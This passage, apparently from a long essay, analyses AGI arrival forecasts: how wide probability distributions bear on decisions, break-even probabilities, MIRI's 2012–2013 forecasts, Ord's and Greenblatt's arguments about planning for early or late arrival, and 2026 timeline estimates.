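| Chance within 100 years (by 2113) | 88% | 73% |

The two intervals share 80 of their 100 years. Both forecasters can truthfully say they don't know which decade AGI will arrive in. Both are also within the limits of the 2012 review and, if "confident" means more than 70% sure, those of the 2013 essay. But the early forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive within 20 years is more than five times the other's. Someone who trusted them equally would average their probabilities, which gives a 27% chance by 2033 and a median of about 2065, coincidentally the same as Muehlhauser's median.

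The two forecasters disagree mostly about the first two decades. If AGI arrived by 2033, that would favor the early forecaster by more than five to one, while no AGI by then would favor the late forecaster by less than two to one. But if both updated only on the absence of AGI by the end of 2033, the early forecaster's median would move from 2035 to 2082 and the late forecaster's from 2080 to 2086, only four years apart.

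## Is a wide distribution too vague to guide a decision?

Two people can both have 80% intervals that span a century, while one gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving within twenty years and the other gives it 8%. A government would plan differently in the two cases. A critic might conclude that wide forecasts are too vague to be useful. The critic could mean that no outcome would prove such forecasts wrong, that they leave people free to act on whichever date suits them, or that spreading probability over many decades makes the near future look safe and so weakens the case for preparing.

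### What would prove a wide forecast wrong?

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique, summarizes the institute's view as "some chance" of AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. No outcome could refute that wording, because even if AGI never arrives, there may have been some chance that it would. A probability distribution is a stronger claim because it assigns a probability to every period.

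A wide forecast does much worse than a narrow one that turns out to be right. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving between 2055 and 2065, while another spreads the same 80% evenly from 2030 to 2150 and so gives that decade only 6.7%. If AGI arrives in that decade, the result favors the narrow forecast by 12 to 1. Otherwise, it favors the wide forecast by almost 5 to 1.

A wide range can also exclude the true answer, as Yudkowsky's guess of 10 to 1000 apples in *I don't know* could have done. When readers discussed the post again in *[SEQ RERUN] “I don’t know.”*, one pointed out that he had left out zero, a fairly likely number. Another explained that Yudkowsky had been assuming an apple tree in bloom, which readers couldn't have known from the range alone. Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2150 is wrong if AGI never arrives.

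One reader argued that if Yudkowsky knew no more about the apple tree than the listener did, his range would add only randomness to the listener's own estimate. Others replied that he might know more about such trees, or reason better from the same facts. Similarly, a wide forecast of AGI is most informative to people who are too sure of a date, and adds little for someone whose probabilities already cover the whole century.

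A forecaster's record on other questions can also reveal intervals that are too wide, since too many of them will contain the true answer.

The charge is fairer against the limits in the 2012 review, which concern how sure people should be, not when AGI will arrive. AGI arriving in 2030 would not prove that anyone in 2012 had good reason to be 95% sure it would arrive by 2100. To test the limits, someone would have to apply them to many claims. If each of a hundred unrelated claims had at least a 10% chance of being true, then on average ten or more would be true, and the chance of three or fewer being true would be less than 1%. Such a test would also help answer the readers who thought Nielsen's range would fit almost any claim.

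### Acting on a convenient date

Someone with a wide forecast gives real probability to both early and late dates, and may be tempted to cite whichever suits the choice they already prefer. For example, a person who dislikes saving for retirement could decide not to save because AGI may arrive within twenty years, then refuse to pay for safety research because it may be centuries away.

A forecaster with a probability distribution has to use the same probabilities for every decision. In 2012, a forecaster using Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 26% chance of arriving within twenty years. That leaves a 74% chance of reaching 2032 without AGI and perhaps needing savings. The chance of waiting more than two centuries would have been only 22%, which is too low to treat AGI as a problem for distant descendants.

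People who decline to give any probabilities have more freedom in their decisions than people who give a wide distribution. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied to them in the 2012 review, citing Bostrom's 2007 work, that nobody can avoid making a prediction about AGI, because choosing whether to fund safety research already implies one.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats doing nothing as neutral, but it is hard to tell what prediction a person's choice implies. For example, the mathematician John Baez decided in the summer of 2010 to leave pure mathematics, and he began interviewing people to help him choose what to do next. That fall he interviewed Yudkowsky, who urged him to consider AI instead of environmental problems. Baez chose to continue with his Azimuth Project, which included work on the mathematics of complex systems.

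The opening post of *What To Do*, an online discussion of this decision, accuses Baez and others who understood the case for AI safety of rationalizing their refusal to work on it. One reader answered that Baez and the others might just estimate the probabilities differently. Baez had defended himself in an earlier discussion, *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, writing that the interview had helped persuade him not to do environmentalism "in the customary sense" and that he wanted to do something new that used his forty years of mathematics.

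According to *Notes from conversation with John Baez* (2012), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Baez believed that AI safety would be important in the future. But if he were to give away $1,000 soon, he would look at Doctors Without Borders and GiveWell's recommended charities. This doesn't imply that he thought AGI unlikely. He may have doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet, or preferred a more certain benefit. To find out whether he was rationalizing, his critics would have needed to know both his probability of AGI and the probability at which he would have changed his plans.

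### Break-even probabilities

The break-even probability of an event is the probability above which a given precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a government can spend $1 million on a precaution that will prevent a $20 million loss if AGI arrives by 2100. The break-even probability is 5%. Anyone who gives AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving by then should favor the precaution, because it prevents an average loss of at least $2 million. Their decision doesn't depend on how they spread that probability over the years before 2100, or on how much probability they give to later centuries.

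If the $1 million precaution would prevent a loss of only $2.5 million, it breaks even at a probability of 40%. At 10%, it prevents an average loss of $250,000, a quarter of its cost. At 90%, it prevents an average loss of $2.25 million, more than twice its cost. Knowing only that the probability is between 10% and 90% therefore doesn't settle whether the precaution is worth its cost.

The table applies both break-even probabilities to three forecasts from 2012 and 2013. For the 2013 essay, "confident" means more than 70% sure.

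| Source of the forecast | Precaution helps if AGI arrives by | Chance of AGI by then | Break-even at 5% | Break-even at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 review | 2100 | 10% to 90% | take it | undecided |
| 2013 essay | 2043 | under 70% | undecided | undecided |
| 2013 essay | 2113 | over 30% | take it | undecided |
| Laplace's rule | 2043 | 35% | take it | leave it |
| Laplace's rule | 2100 | 61% | take it | take it |

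Laplace's rule gives a very wide forecast, but it yields a definite answer in every case because it assigns one probability to each period. The limits often leave the decision open because they allow many different forecasts, some of them narrow. A critic who finds the MIRI texts too vague to act on should therefore object to the limits rather than to the width of anyone's distribution.

The period a precaution covers matters as much as its break-even probability. Muehlhauser's 2013 essay sets no lower limit on the chance of AGI by 2043, so it can't justify a precaution that helps only if AGI arrives by then, even one with a low break-even probability. The 2012 review sets no lower limit for any date before 2100. If a forecaster also assumes a constant hazard rate, the review's limits imply a 2% to 38% chance of AGI by 2030. That range rules out a precaution for those years that breaks even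 at 40%, but it doesn't settle whether to take one that breaks even at 5%.

Precautions may also fail. If the one that would prevent a $20 million loss has only a one in ten chance of working, its break-even probability rises from 5% to 50%. That falls between the limits of 10% and 90%, so the limits are no longer enough to decide whether to take it. In the discussion of Baez's interviews, one commenter asked another for three numbers that would allow this kind of calculation: the value of a good outcome from advanced AI, its current probability, and how much that probability would rise if the person gave another tenth of their assets to the cause. The last number can't be worked out from a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

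Yudkowsky thought the stakes were so high that AGI's arrival date hardly affected the decision. He told Baez that even a large chance of saving 95% rather than 80% of existing species this century mattered far less than a tiny chance of preventing human extinction or a badly built AI. On those values, the break-even probability is far below 1%, and every forecast within the 2012 review's limits is above that. This fits his remark in the interview that timescales should not dominate Baez's choice.

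The argument replaces a disagreement about dates with one about very small probabilities, which are even harder to check. One reader noted that ordinary events, including global warming, also affect the risk of extinction, so environmental work also has a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Another suspected that people find it easier to imagine ever larger benefits than ever smaller probabilities. If so, they tend to overestimate the value of long shots.

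### When a forecaster has only a range

Someone who knows only that the chance of AGI by 2100 is between 10% and 90% can still decide whether to take the precaution that breaks even at 40%, by weighting the possibilities. If 10% and 90% seem equally plausible, the average is 50%, so the precaution is worth taking. In *What To Do*, one participant called error bars on probabilities a cute idea for which life is too short. This is right for a single decision that someone must make now, because only the average affects the choice. The error bars matter more if the decision can wait, since a forecaster unsure whether the chance is 10% or 90% may soon learn which is closer to the truth.

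Some philosophers object that a person with so little evidence has no reason to choose equal weights, or any others. They would represent that person's opinion with the whole set of probabilities from 10% to 90%, which they call an imprecise probability. The person then needs a rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities.

A cautious rule is to compare the worst cases. Without the precaution, the average loss could be as high as $2.25 million, while the precaution costs $1 million whatever happens, so a cautious person takes it. An optimist who compares the best cases skips the precaution, because the average loss without it could be as low as $250,000. A more permissive rule allows either choice, since each is best for some probability in the set.

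The permissive rule lets people act on whichever date they like, within limits. The cautious rule removes that freedom, but for a precaution like this one it amounts to assuming AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought nobody had good reason to be that confident.

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued against imprecise probabilities with an example of two bets, which can also be applied to AGI. The first bet pays $15 if AGI arrives by 2100 and loses $10 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if AGI doesn't arrive by then and loses $10 if it does. For probabilities between 10% and 90%, the average result of each bet ranges from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $12.50, so the permissive rule allows a person to refuse both. But together the two bets pay $5 whatever happens, so refusing both is plainly a mistake. Elga concluded that a rational person's probabilities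 should be precise.

A defender of imprecise probabilities can answer that someone who expects both offers should judge them together, and will then accept both. This answer works for bets made a minute apart, but it is less helpful for decisions about AGI, which different institutions make over many years without knowing what choices will come later.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if maximizing the average of some measure of value. Baez objected that the theorem assumes people can list and rank their options, and that someone changing careers can do neither. A commenter answered that an unknown option shouldn't affect the choice between two known ones, and asked how Baez could justify choosing one option over another if he didn't know how to rank them. People who have to choose can pick an option without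 believing it is better, but then they can't give the forecast as their reason.

### Does more uncertainty make the near future safer?

Yudkowsky did not give Baez a date. In the online discussion after the interview, he explained that he had no logical way of knowing the answer and was reluctant to make one up. He thought the timescale was much harder to guess than whether an intelligence explosion would happen at all.

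A participant in *What To Do* called this hypocrisy, since Yudkowsky had criticized people who answer "I don't know" about the apple tree. Another replied that Yudkowsky's post was about people who won't give any probability distribution, whereas a person with little evidence may reasonably refuse to give a narrow one. This participant described spreading probability broadly as the technical way to say "I don't know", and also recalled, without being sure of the year, that Yudkowsky divided his planning effort equally between the years before and after 2040, so he clearly had some distribution in mind.

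The defense explains how Yudkowsky could be very uncertain and still have a forecast, but not why he kept the forecast to himself. In the post, he had allowed saying "I don't know" to avoid misleading listeners who don't know about probability distributions, but Baez, a mathematician, did know about them.

The next reply accepted the defense and drew an awkward conclusion from it. The more someone spreads out their probability, the less of it falls in the near future, so the less confident people are about when humans will go extinct, the safer they should feel.

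Widening a forecast makes AGI seem less urgent if a person starts with a near-term forecast and stretches it later. Suppose someone in 2011 thought AGI would arrive within 25 years, with every year equally likely. They would put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 80%. If they spread the probability evenly over 100 years, the chance falls to 20%, and over 500 years it falls to 4%. But the median wait also grows, from 12.5 years to 50 and then to 250, so the person feels safer because they now expect AGI later.

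The result is different if the forecaster becomes less sure but keeps the same median. In the next table, the median wait is 50 years. The distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an interval that starts at half the median ends at twice the median.

| 80% interval for the wait | AGI within 20 years | AGI within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 62.5 years | almost 0% | almost 100% |
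| 25 to 100 years | 5% | 90% |
| 10 to 250 years | 23% | 71% |
| 5 to 500 years | 31% | 65% |

More uncertainty raises the chance of AGI within 20 years from almost zero to nearly a third. It also lowers the chance of AGI within 100 years, because a wider forecast gives more probability to very long waits. With these forecasts, widening moves the chance of AGI by any deadline toward 50%, so the reply is right only about deadlines after the median. If a precaution helps only when AGI arrives within 20 years, and breaks even when the chance of that is 10%, the two most certain forecasters should reject it and the two least certain should take it.

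The same reader remarked that "50% before 2040" didn't sound like a very spread-out distribution. A median can't show how spread out a forecast is, but the reader had a point about the early half of the probability, which had to fit into the 29 years from 2011, an average of about 1.7 percentage points a year. Yudkowsky could have spread the other half over a much longer period after 2040 without lowering the probability of AGI before then.

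Even when a wider distribution lowers the estimated danger over the next decade, the danger over a century can remain high. The novelist Greg Egan, who also took part in the debate on Baez's blog, thought an AI disaster was immensely unlikely. A participant in *What To Do* objected that a small chance every year can build into near certainty, and another added the condition "If independent." A known 2% chance each year gives an 87% chance over a century. But if a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or zero, because some unknown obstacle may make AGI impossible, the chance over a century is only 43%.

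Some participants gave probabilities of disaster without dates, which are harder to use than a wide forecast. One reader, trying to interpret a comment by Yudkowsky, asked for calculations to support even a 1% chance that badly built AI would wipe out humanity, and wished the claim had a date, such as the next 50 years. Another replied that nobody could reasonably go below about 12%, provided civilization lasted long enough, but did not know how to estimate how long that might be. If the 12% is spread evenly over the next 100 years, the chance of disaster in the next 50 is 6%. If it is spread evenly over the next 1,000 years, the chance is 0.6%. Suppose a precaution would prevent a disaster in those 50 years but is worth taking only if the chance of one is above 5%. It would be worth taking in the first case but not in the second.

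## Should plans lean towards early or late arrival?

In 2013, an organization like MIRI had to divide a small budget between work that could help soon and work that would take decades to produce results. Fallenstein and Mennen gave advice on this choice at the end of their paper, in a passage that MIRI quoted when announcing it. They wrote that a Pareto distribution calls for a "much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as a normal distribution.

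### What the shape of the curve implies

Suppose the median wait from 2013 until taxiing begins is 57 years. Like Laplace's rule, a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 then gives more probability to very early and very late dates than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 years, and less to the decades in between. The chance that taxiing begins between 2053 and 2093 is 17% under the Pareto distribution and 68% under the normal one. A planner who simply followed the probabilities would therefore prepare more for the next twenty years and the twenty-second century, and less for the decades around 2070.

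To favor short-term strategies, a planner also needs a premise about the value of acting early, most naturally that preparation for late arrival can wait. If the run-up to AGI has not begun by 2050, people can prepare then, probably with more money and better knowledge of what AGI will look like. If it begins in 2025, it will be too late to do the work that was needed by then. This is a good reason to postpone writing safety rules for a machine that nobody can yet design, but not to postpone training researchers, because a field that takes thirty years to mature has to start thirty years before it is needed.

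Taxiing complicates the argument further. Suppose it always lasts ten years and everyone can see it happening. People could then postpone a three-year project until taxiing begins and still finish with seven years to spare, but they would have to start a twenty-year project at least ten years before taxiing begins, so the slow project is more urgent. Fallenstein and Mennen's advice is strongest if taxiing is short or hard to recognize, because it then gives people little useful warning.

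### What MIRI would have done with less time

The systems engineer who expected AGI around 2025, forty years before Muehlhauser's median estimate, asked him what MIRI would do differently if it accepted the earlier date. Muehlhauser answered by describing what the staff would have done if they had accepted that date a year and a half before.

They would have dropped longer-term investments such as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches people to reason better, and "strategic" research such as forecasting AI and studying the economics of an intelligence explosion. They would then have built the most persuasive case they could that AGI was very near and presented it to all the wealthy people they knew. They would have used whatever money they could raise quickly to hire the best mathematicians willing to work on Friendly AI, the institute's term for AI designed to be reliably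 good for people. They would have done almost nothing beyond that in-house research. Muehlhauser added that Yudkowsky and others might have had different ideas.

Muehlhauser's answer is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark that trying to time the intelligence explosion was "a huge distraction". Yudkowsky granted that the probability distribution was important. The reader who had asked for his calculation replied that, by Yudkowsky's own account, the date affected how he divided resources between CFAR and MIRI. Muehlhauser's list supports the reader, since CFAR was the first thing he would have cut.

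Yudkowsky's remark is easier to defend for smaller disagreements. Refining a forecast is worthwhile only when the dates still in dispute lead to different plans. If MIRI would have kept supporting CFAR whether the median was 2065 or 2080, spending a month choosing between those dates would have been a waste.

Even assuming an early date, people disagreed about what to do. The engineer thought abstract work on a provably safe design was useless until somebody finished it, and doubted that anyone would finish in time. They preferred to study designs programmers were already working on, such as OpenCog, and to devise safety procedures for running those projects. If only twelve years were left, Muehlhauser would have spent nearly everything on the kind of mathematics the engineer expected to come too late.

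### Can people plan decades ahead?

The case for slow projects assumes that people can usefully influence events decades away. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013), a published email exchange, began with Scott Aaronson asking how anyone could act on the danger of unfriendly AI when people knew so little about it. At the time, Aaronson thought AGI was probably several centuries away. Muehlhauser asked whether he would keep the objection if he shared the distribution of arrival dates in "When Will AI Be Created?". Aaronson said no, because if he gave significant weight to AI within a few decades, he would almost certainly have different views about the most pressing tasks.

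Muehlhauser wanted to test a harder objection. Even if AGI was fairly likely in the second half of the century, people in 2013 might have no way of knowing what would help. A highly targeted action could have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If that was usually true, it was a reason to favor broad measures that would help people handle any future crisis, such as better decision-making institutions or more widespread rationality, over work like Yudkowsky's mathematics of Friendly AI.

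He asked Jonah Sinick to look for historical evidence. An early draft of the 2012 review had included a paragraph on three people who had reasoned well about the future, but Muehlhauser and Salamon cut it because they had no time to check the stories. Sinick now checked them, and none turned out to be a good model for planning decades ahead:

- The physicist Leo Szilard kept his patent on the nuclear chain reaction from the Nazis. Sinick thought the danger was obvious and already present, so this required little foresight.
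- Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear power plants anticipated some details of later accidents. It ran to 21 volumes, however, and readers could have picked out the successful predictions afterward.
- The chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out in 1896 how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. He greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to benefit humanity.

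Arrhenius's case is the most troubling for a planner because a correct forecast of what will happen can still lead to the wrong plan. His physics was good and he forecast an event many decades away, but people who burned more fuel because of his forecast would have done harm.

Sinick's investigation of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about population and dwindling resources, showed how easily people can misread past forecasts. At first he dismissed the book because its authors were 31 or younger, had few credentials in forecasting, and seemed to have predicted a disaster that never came. After reading it, he concluded that many critics and defenders had misrepresented it. Its main claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if exponential growth in resource use continued. He found no significant prediction that had proved wrong. But the book gave no explicit policy recommendations,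 so it is not evidence that people can turn a careful forecast into a useful plan.

MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, which summarized the first results in September 2013, also includes a story that would strongly support slow projects if it were true. In the story, the Ford Foundation set up a think tank in India ten years before the country's 1991 financial crisis. The think tank seemed to achieve nothing for a decade, but then people it had influenced helped India adopt policies that led to a quick recovery, supposedly worth trillions of dollars. Sinick couldn't find a source or contact who could confirm the story.

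MIRI drew no confident conclusions from so few cases. Open Philanthropy's later review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, similarly reports that little could be learned from past long-range forecasting exercises, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to score. Planners therefore have little historical evidence for deciding how much to discount a slow project for the chance that it will miss its target.

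### Ord's case for slow projects

The chance that AGI will arrive before a project is finished is easier to estimate. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates it from a wide forecast for "transformative AI". By this he loosely means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026, or from about 2029 to 2126. Like Fallenstein and Mennen's distribution, his is heavily skewed, with the late end of the interval much further from the median than the early end.

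Ord doesn't expect a warning as clear as taxiing. He thinks people are very unlikely to learn the date until the events are upon them, when only the bluntest responses will be left. They therefore have to choose their projects while still uncertain.

Ord's main example is writing a book. He allows about five years to plan and write it, find a publisher, get it published and give it time to influence readers. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within those five years. This fits the rest of his forecast, since a straight line between his 10% mark at 3 years and his 50% mark at 12 gives 19% at five years. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be if he ignored AI. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's survival, Ord thought there was no time for another. He now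 thinks that argument was weaker than he believed.

A 20% discount is small compared with the usual differences between projects. A person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so it can lose a fifth of its value and still come first. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time after allowing for AI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he says a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of a quick one.

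Slow projects can have such large effects because they grow. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he could have had by donating alone. But these are successes he remembers, and most new organizations don't grow like this, so a fair estimate has to include the ones that failed.

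Ord also thinks slow projects need a different design. If AI transforms the world in 2035, the US will have held two more presidential elections, China may be making its own advanced chips, and other companies may be in the lead. People planning for that world should rely less on the politicians and companies of 2026, and be more open to measures that would be politically impossible today. They should also avoid saying things that will discredit them if AGI is late.

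Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But he worries that people who already work on AI safety and governance may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early date. In the interview he proposes that they specialize. Someone who can achieve something now should do so, someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, and the community should make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period.

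This arrangement suits a field with hundreds of people better than it would have suited MIRI in 2013. Muehlhauser told the engineer that supporting Friendly AI research then meant supporting MIRI. If MIRI had dropped its long-term work to prepare for 2025, few others would have been left to prepare for 2065.

### Does early arrival offer more leverage?

Ord's discount covers only the probability that a project will be finished in time. A planner also has to consider leverage, which is how much good the same effort does depending on when AGI arrives. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should be wide, but thought that most people should still focus on early arrival because their work would have more leverage in that case.

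He gave several reasons. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution matters more. The world will also closely resemble the present one, so planners can aim at it more accurately. He also considered early arrival more dangerous, and most safety measures do more good where the danger is greater. Finally, people tend to think more practically about events that are close.

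Greenblatt also expected earlier dates than Ord. He gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. Ord's forecast was for a somewhat different event, but if full automation is the deadline for a five-year book, the book keeps 50% of its value under Greenblatt's forecast and 80% under Ord's. This makes the book only 1.6 times as valuable under Ord's forecast. A tenfold difference in leverage would matter far more, so the two could agree on every date and still recommend different work.

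He also argued that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AGI comes early. For example, a safety technique tested on the AI systems of 2026 may still be useful in 2040, but a book that is only half-finished in 2028 wouldn't help if AGI arrived that year. Another commenter doubted that short-term plans do so little harm in the long run, because Anthropic and other companies had used the prospect of early AGI to justify advancing AI themselves.

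Ord had already accepted part of this reply. He wrote that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. The remaining dispute is over how large the advantage is and whether it applies to every kind of work.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), published two months before Ord's essay, suggests that planning for early arrival is not obviously more valuable than planning for late arrival. It compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. According to the note, early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI taking over, but later dates leave more time to raise money, train people and understand the problem. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to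 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

The value of preventing a takeover also depends on what happens afterward. It is much lower if a few people then seize all power. The note's two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chances of avoiding such failures and multiplied them together. Mia's estimate of the future's value was 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and Will's was 54% higher. On Will's figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should work on the 2027 world instead only if they could cut it there by more than 1.54 points.

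Forethought considers it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once would meet this condition. Funders probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for dates around 2045. Mia and Will called many of their inputs guesses and said they might have favored 2027 on another day. Their comparison is more useful for showing that leverage depends on the type of work than for its numbers.

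### Planning for the earliest 10%

In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), Alexey Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, thinks that planners should use the date by which dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving and ignore the median. He compares them to engineers, who need to know the earliest time a bridge might collapse, not the average time. A theory of AI safety finished just in time for the median date will be too late in half of all cases.

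Turchin applied this reasoning to a large survey of AI researchers, whose combined probability of human-level AI rose by roughly 1.25 percentage points a year from 2018. At that rate, the probability reaches 10% in 2026. Elsewhere in the paper he suggests a threshold of 5%, which the probability reaches in 2022. Using the lower threshold therefore moves his deadline four years earlier, and he offers no calculation to show which threshold is better.

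The bridge comparison works well for preparations that last. Engineers who reinforce a bridge ten years too early lose little, because it stays reinforced. If a finished theory of AI safety would be just as useful in 2060 as in 2030, people should try to have it ready by the early date, provided that hurrying doesn't make it worse, as it often does. Turchin himself warned that rushed actions could damage slower efforts with a better chance of success. His example was a quick attempt to ban AI, which he expected to fail and to harm long-term safety research.

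The rule also ignores how quickly the probability rises after the 10% date. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, but one gives it a 90% chance by 2035 and the other only 15%. A six-year project would probably finish too late on the first forecast and in good time on the second, yet Turchin's rule sets the same deadline for both. Applied to Ord's forecast, which also has a 10% date of 2029, the rule would exclude his book.

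### Dividing a budget

An example with invented values shows how probability, leverage and the time a project takes to produce results combine. In 2026 a funder can support two projects. The quick one takes a few months, so AGI almost certainly won't arrive before it is finished. It is worth 3 points if AGI arrives within five years and 1 point if AGI arrives later, because other people will have done similar work by then. The slow project takes five years and is worth 3 points if it is finished before AGI arrives, and nothing otherwise.

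With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, the average values are

quick: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

slow: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

The slow project is better, even though it has a one in five chance of achieving nothing. If that chance were 50%, the quick project would be better, averaging 2 points to the slow project's 1.5. The two would be equal at 40%.

The first dollars a project receives usually do the most good. If each extra dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should put the whole budget into the better project. Suppose instead that a project needs four times as much money to do twice as much good. The funder should then split the budget in proportion to the squares of the two averages. In Ord's case the squares are 1.96 and 5.76, so the quick project should get about 25% of the budget. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

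| Case | Quick project's average | Slow project's average | Share for the quick project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.4 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 5% chance of AGI within five years | 1.1 | 2.85 | 13% |
| 50% chance of AGI within five years | 2.0 | 1.5 | 64% |
| Quick project worth 10 points if AGI is early | 2.8 | 2.4 | 58% |
| Slow project takes ten years | 1.4 | 1.8 | 38% |

The last row uses a 40% chance that AGI arrives within ten years, about what Ord's forecast implies. At that chance, the quick project becomes the better one if the slow project takes more than 12 years or, with the dates unchanged, if the quick project is worth more than 8 points in the early case. Greenblatt's reply to Ord is persuasive if early leverage is that high, but much less so if it is only two or three times greater than in the late case.

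The same example can be used to check Fallenstein and Mennen's conclusion. For someone in 2013 who treated the start of taxiing as the deadline, the chance that taxiing would start within five years was 8% under the Pareto distribution and 0.5% under the normal one. Despite this seventeenfold difference, switching from the normal to the Pareto distribution raises the quick project's share only from 10% to 15% if the project is worth 3 points in the early case. If it is worth 10 points, the share rises from 11% to 28%.

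## How do the forecasts of 2012 and 2013 look from 2026?

By December 2026, thirteen years after Fallenstein and Mennen's paper, AI systems were speeding up AI research, but AGI had not arrived. A single event can't show whether the forecasters of 2012 and 2013 were well calibrated, but we can compare their forecasts by the probability each gave to what has happened so far.

The fact that AGI has not arrived by 2026 gives little reason to favor one of these forecasts over another. The next table uses the four median dates that people at MIRI and one of its readers gave in 2013. It assumes a constant hazard rate for each, because none of the four forecasters published a full distribution.

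| Forecaster | Median | No AGI by the end of 2026 | AGI between 2027 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems engineer | 2025 | 47% | 9.7% |
| Yudkowsky | 2035 | 66% | 7.9% |
| Muehlhauser | 2065 | 84% | 4.4% |
| Shulman | 2080 | 87% | 3.5% |

The forecasters who expected AGI later have done better so far, but Shulman gave less than twice the probability that the engineer did to AGI not arriving by 2026. If AGI arrives between 2027 and 2030, Yudkowsky will have given that outcome a little over twice the probability that Shulman did. That would be mild evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, even though their forecasts were forty-five years apart.

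### The chance of early taxiing

Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast is easier to test because taxiing has to begin before AGI arrives. The simplest heavy-tailed forecast of 2013 gave a 57/(57 + m) chance that taxiing would not begin within the next m years. For the 13 years to 2026, this is 57/70, or 81%, leaving a 19% chance that taxiing would begin by then. The table compares this with three other forecasts.

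| Forecast made in 2013 | Median start of taxiing | Chance of a start by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto distribution with exponent 1 | 2070 | 19% |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 20 years | 2070 | 1% |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 40 years, cut off at 2013 | 2074 | 6% |
| Davidson's 1/300 prior, counting calendar years | about 2370 | 4% |

If taxiing has begun, this favors the Pareto forecast over the narrower bell curve by about 13 to 1, but over the wider one by only 3 to 1. The last forecast has the same kind of heavy tail as the first, but its median is so late that it leaves little probability for 2026. To do well, a forecast therefore needed a fairly early median as well as a heavy tail.

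If taxiing has not begun, the narrower bell curve is favored over the Pareto forecast by about 1.2 to 1. The Pareto forecaster would also have to put the median further wait at 70 years, until 2096.

### Has taxiing begun?

Researchers are taxiing if they can see clearly how much work remains before AGI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes AI forecasts, made the kind of estimate that taxiing should allow. It estimated when a company would reach a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group made separate estimates from the length of the coding tasks AI could complete, how much AI sped up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates.

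For the estimate from programmers' speed, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought a company would reach the milestone when AI made its programmers twenty times as fast as normal. On those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and the company reaches the milestone in about May 2028.

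A large error in the first number changes the date little. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, the date moves to May 2029. If it made them four times as fast, the average that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, the date moves to September 2027. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months instead of five, the milestone would be delayed until early 2030. Nobody could have made this calculation in 2013, when researchers had trouble finding any good measure of software progress.

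The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The same few people guessed the threshold for each one, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

People who can foresee how AI will develop should also not be badly surprised by what happens next. Less than three months later, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level, which even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere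 from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so researchers were unsure even how fast they were currently progressing.

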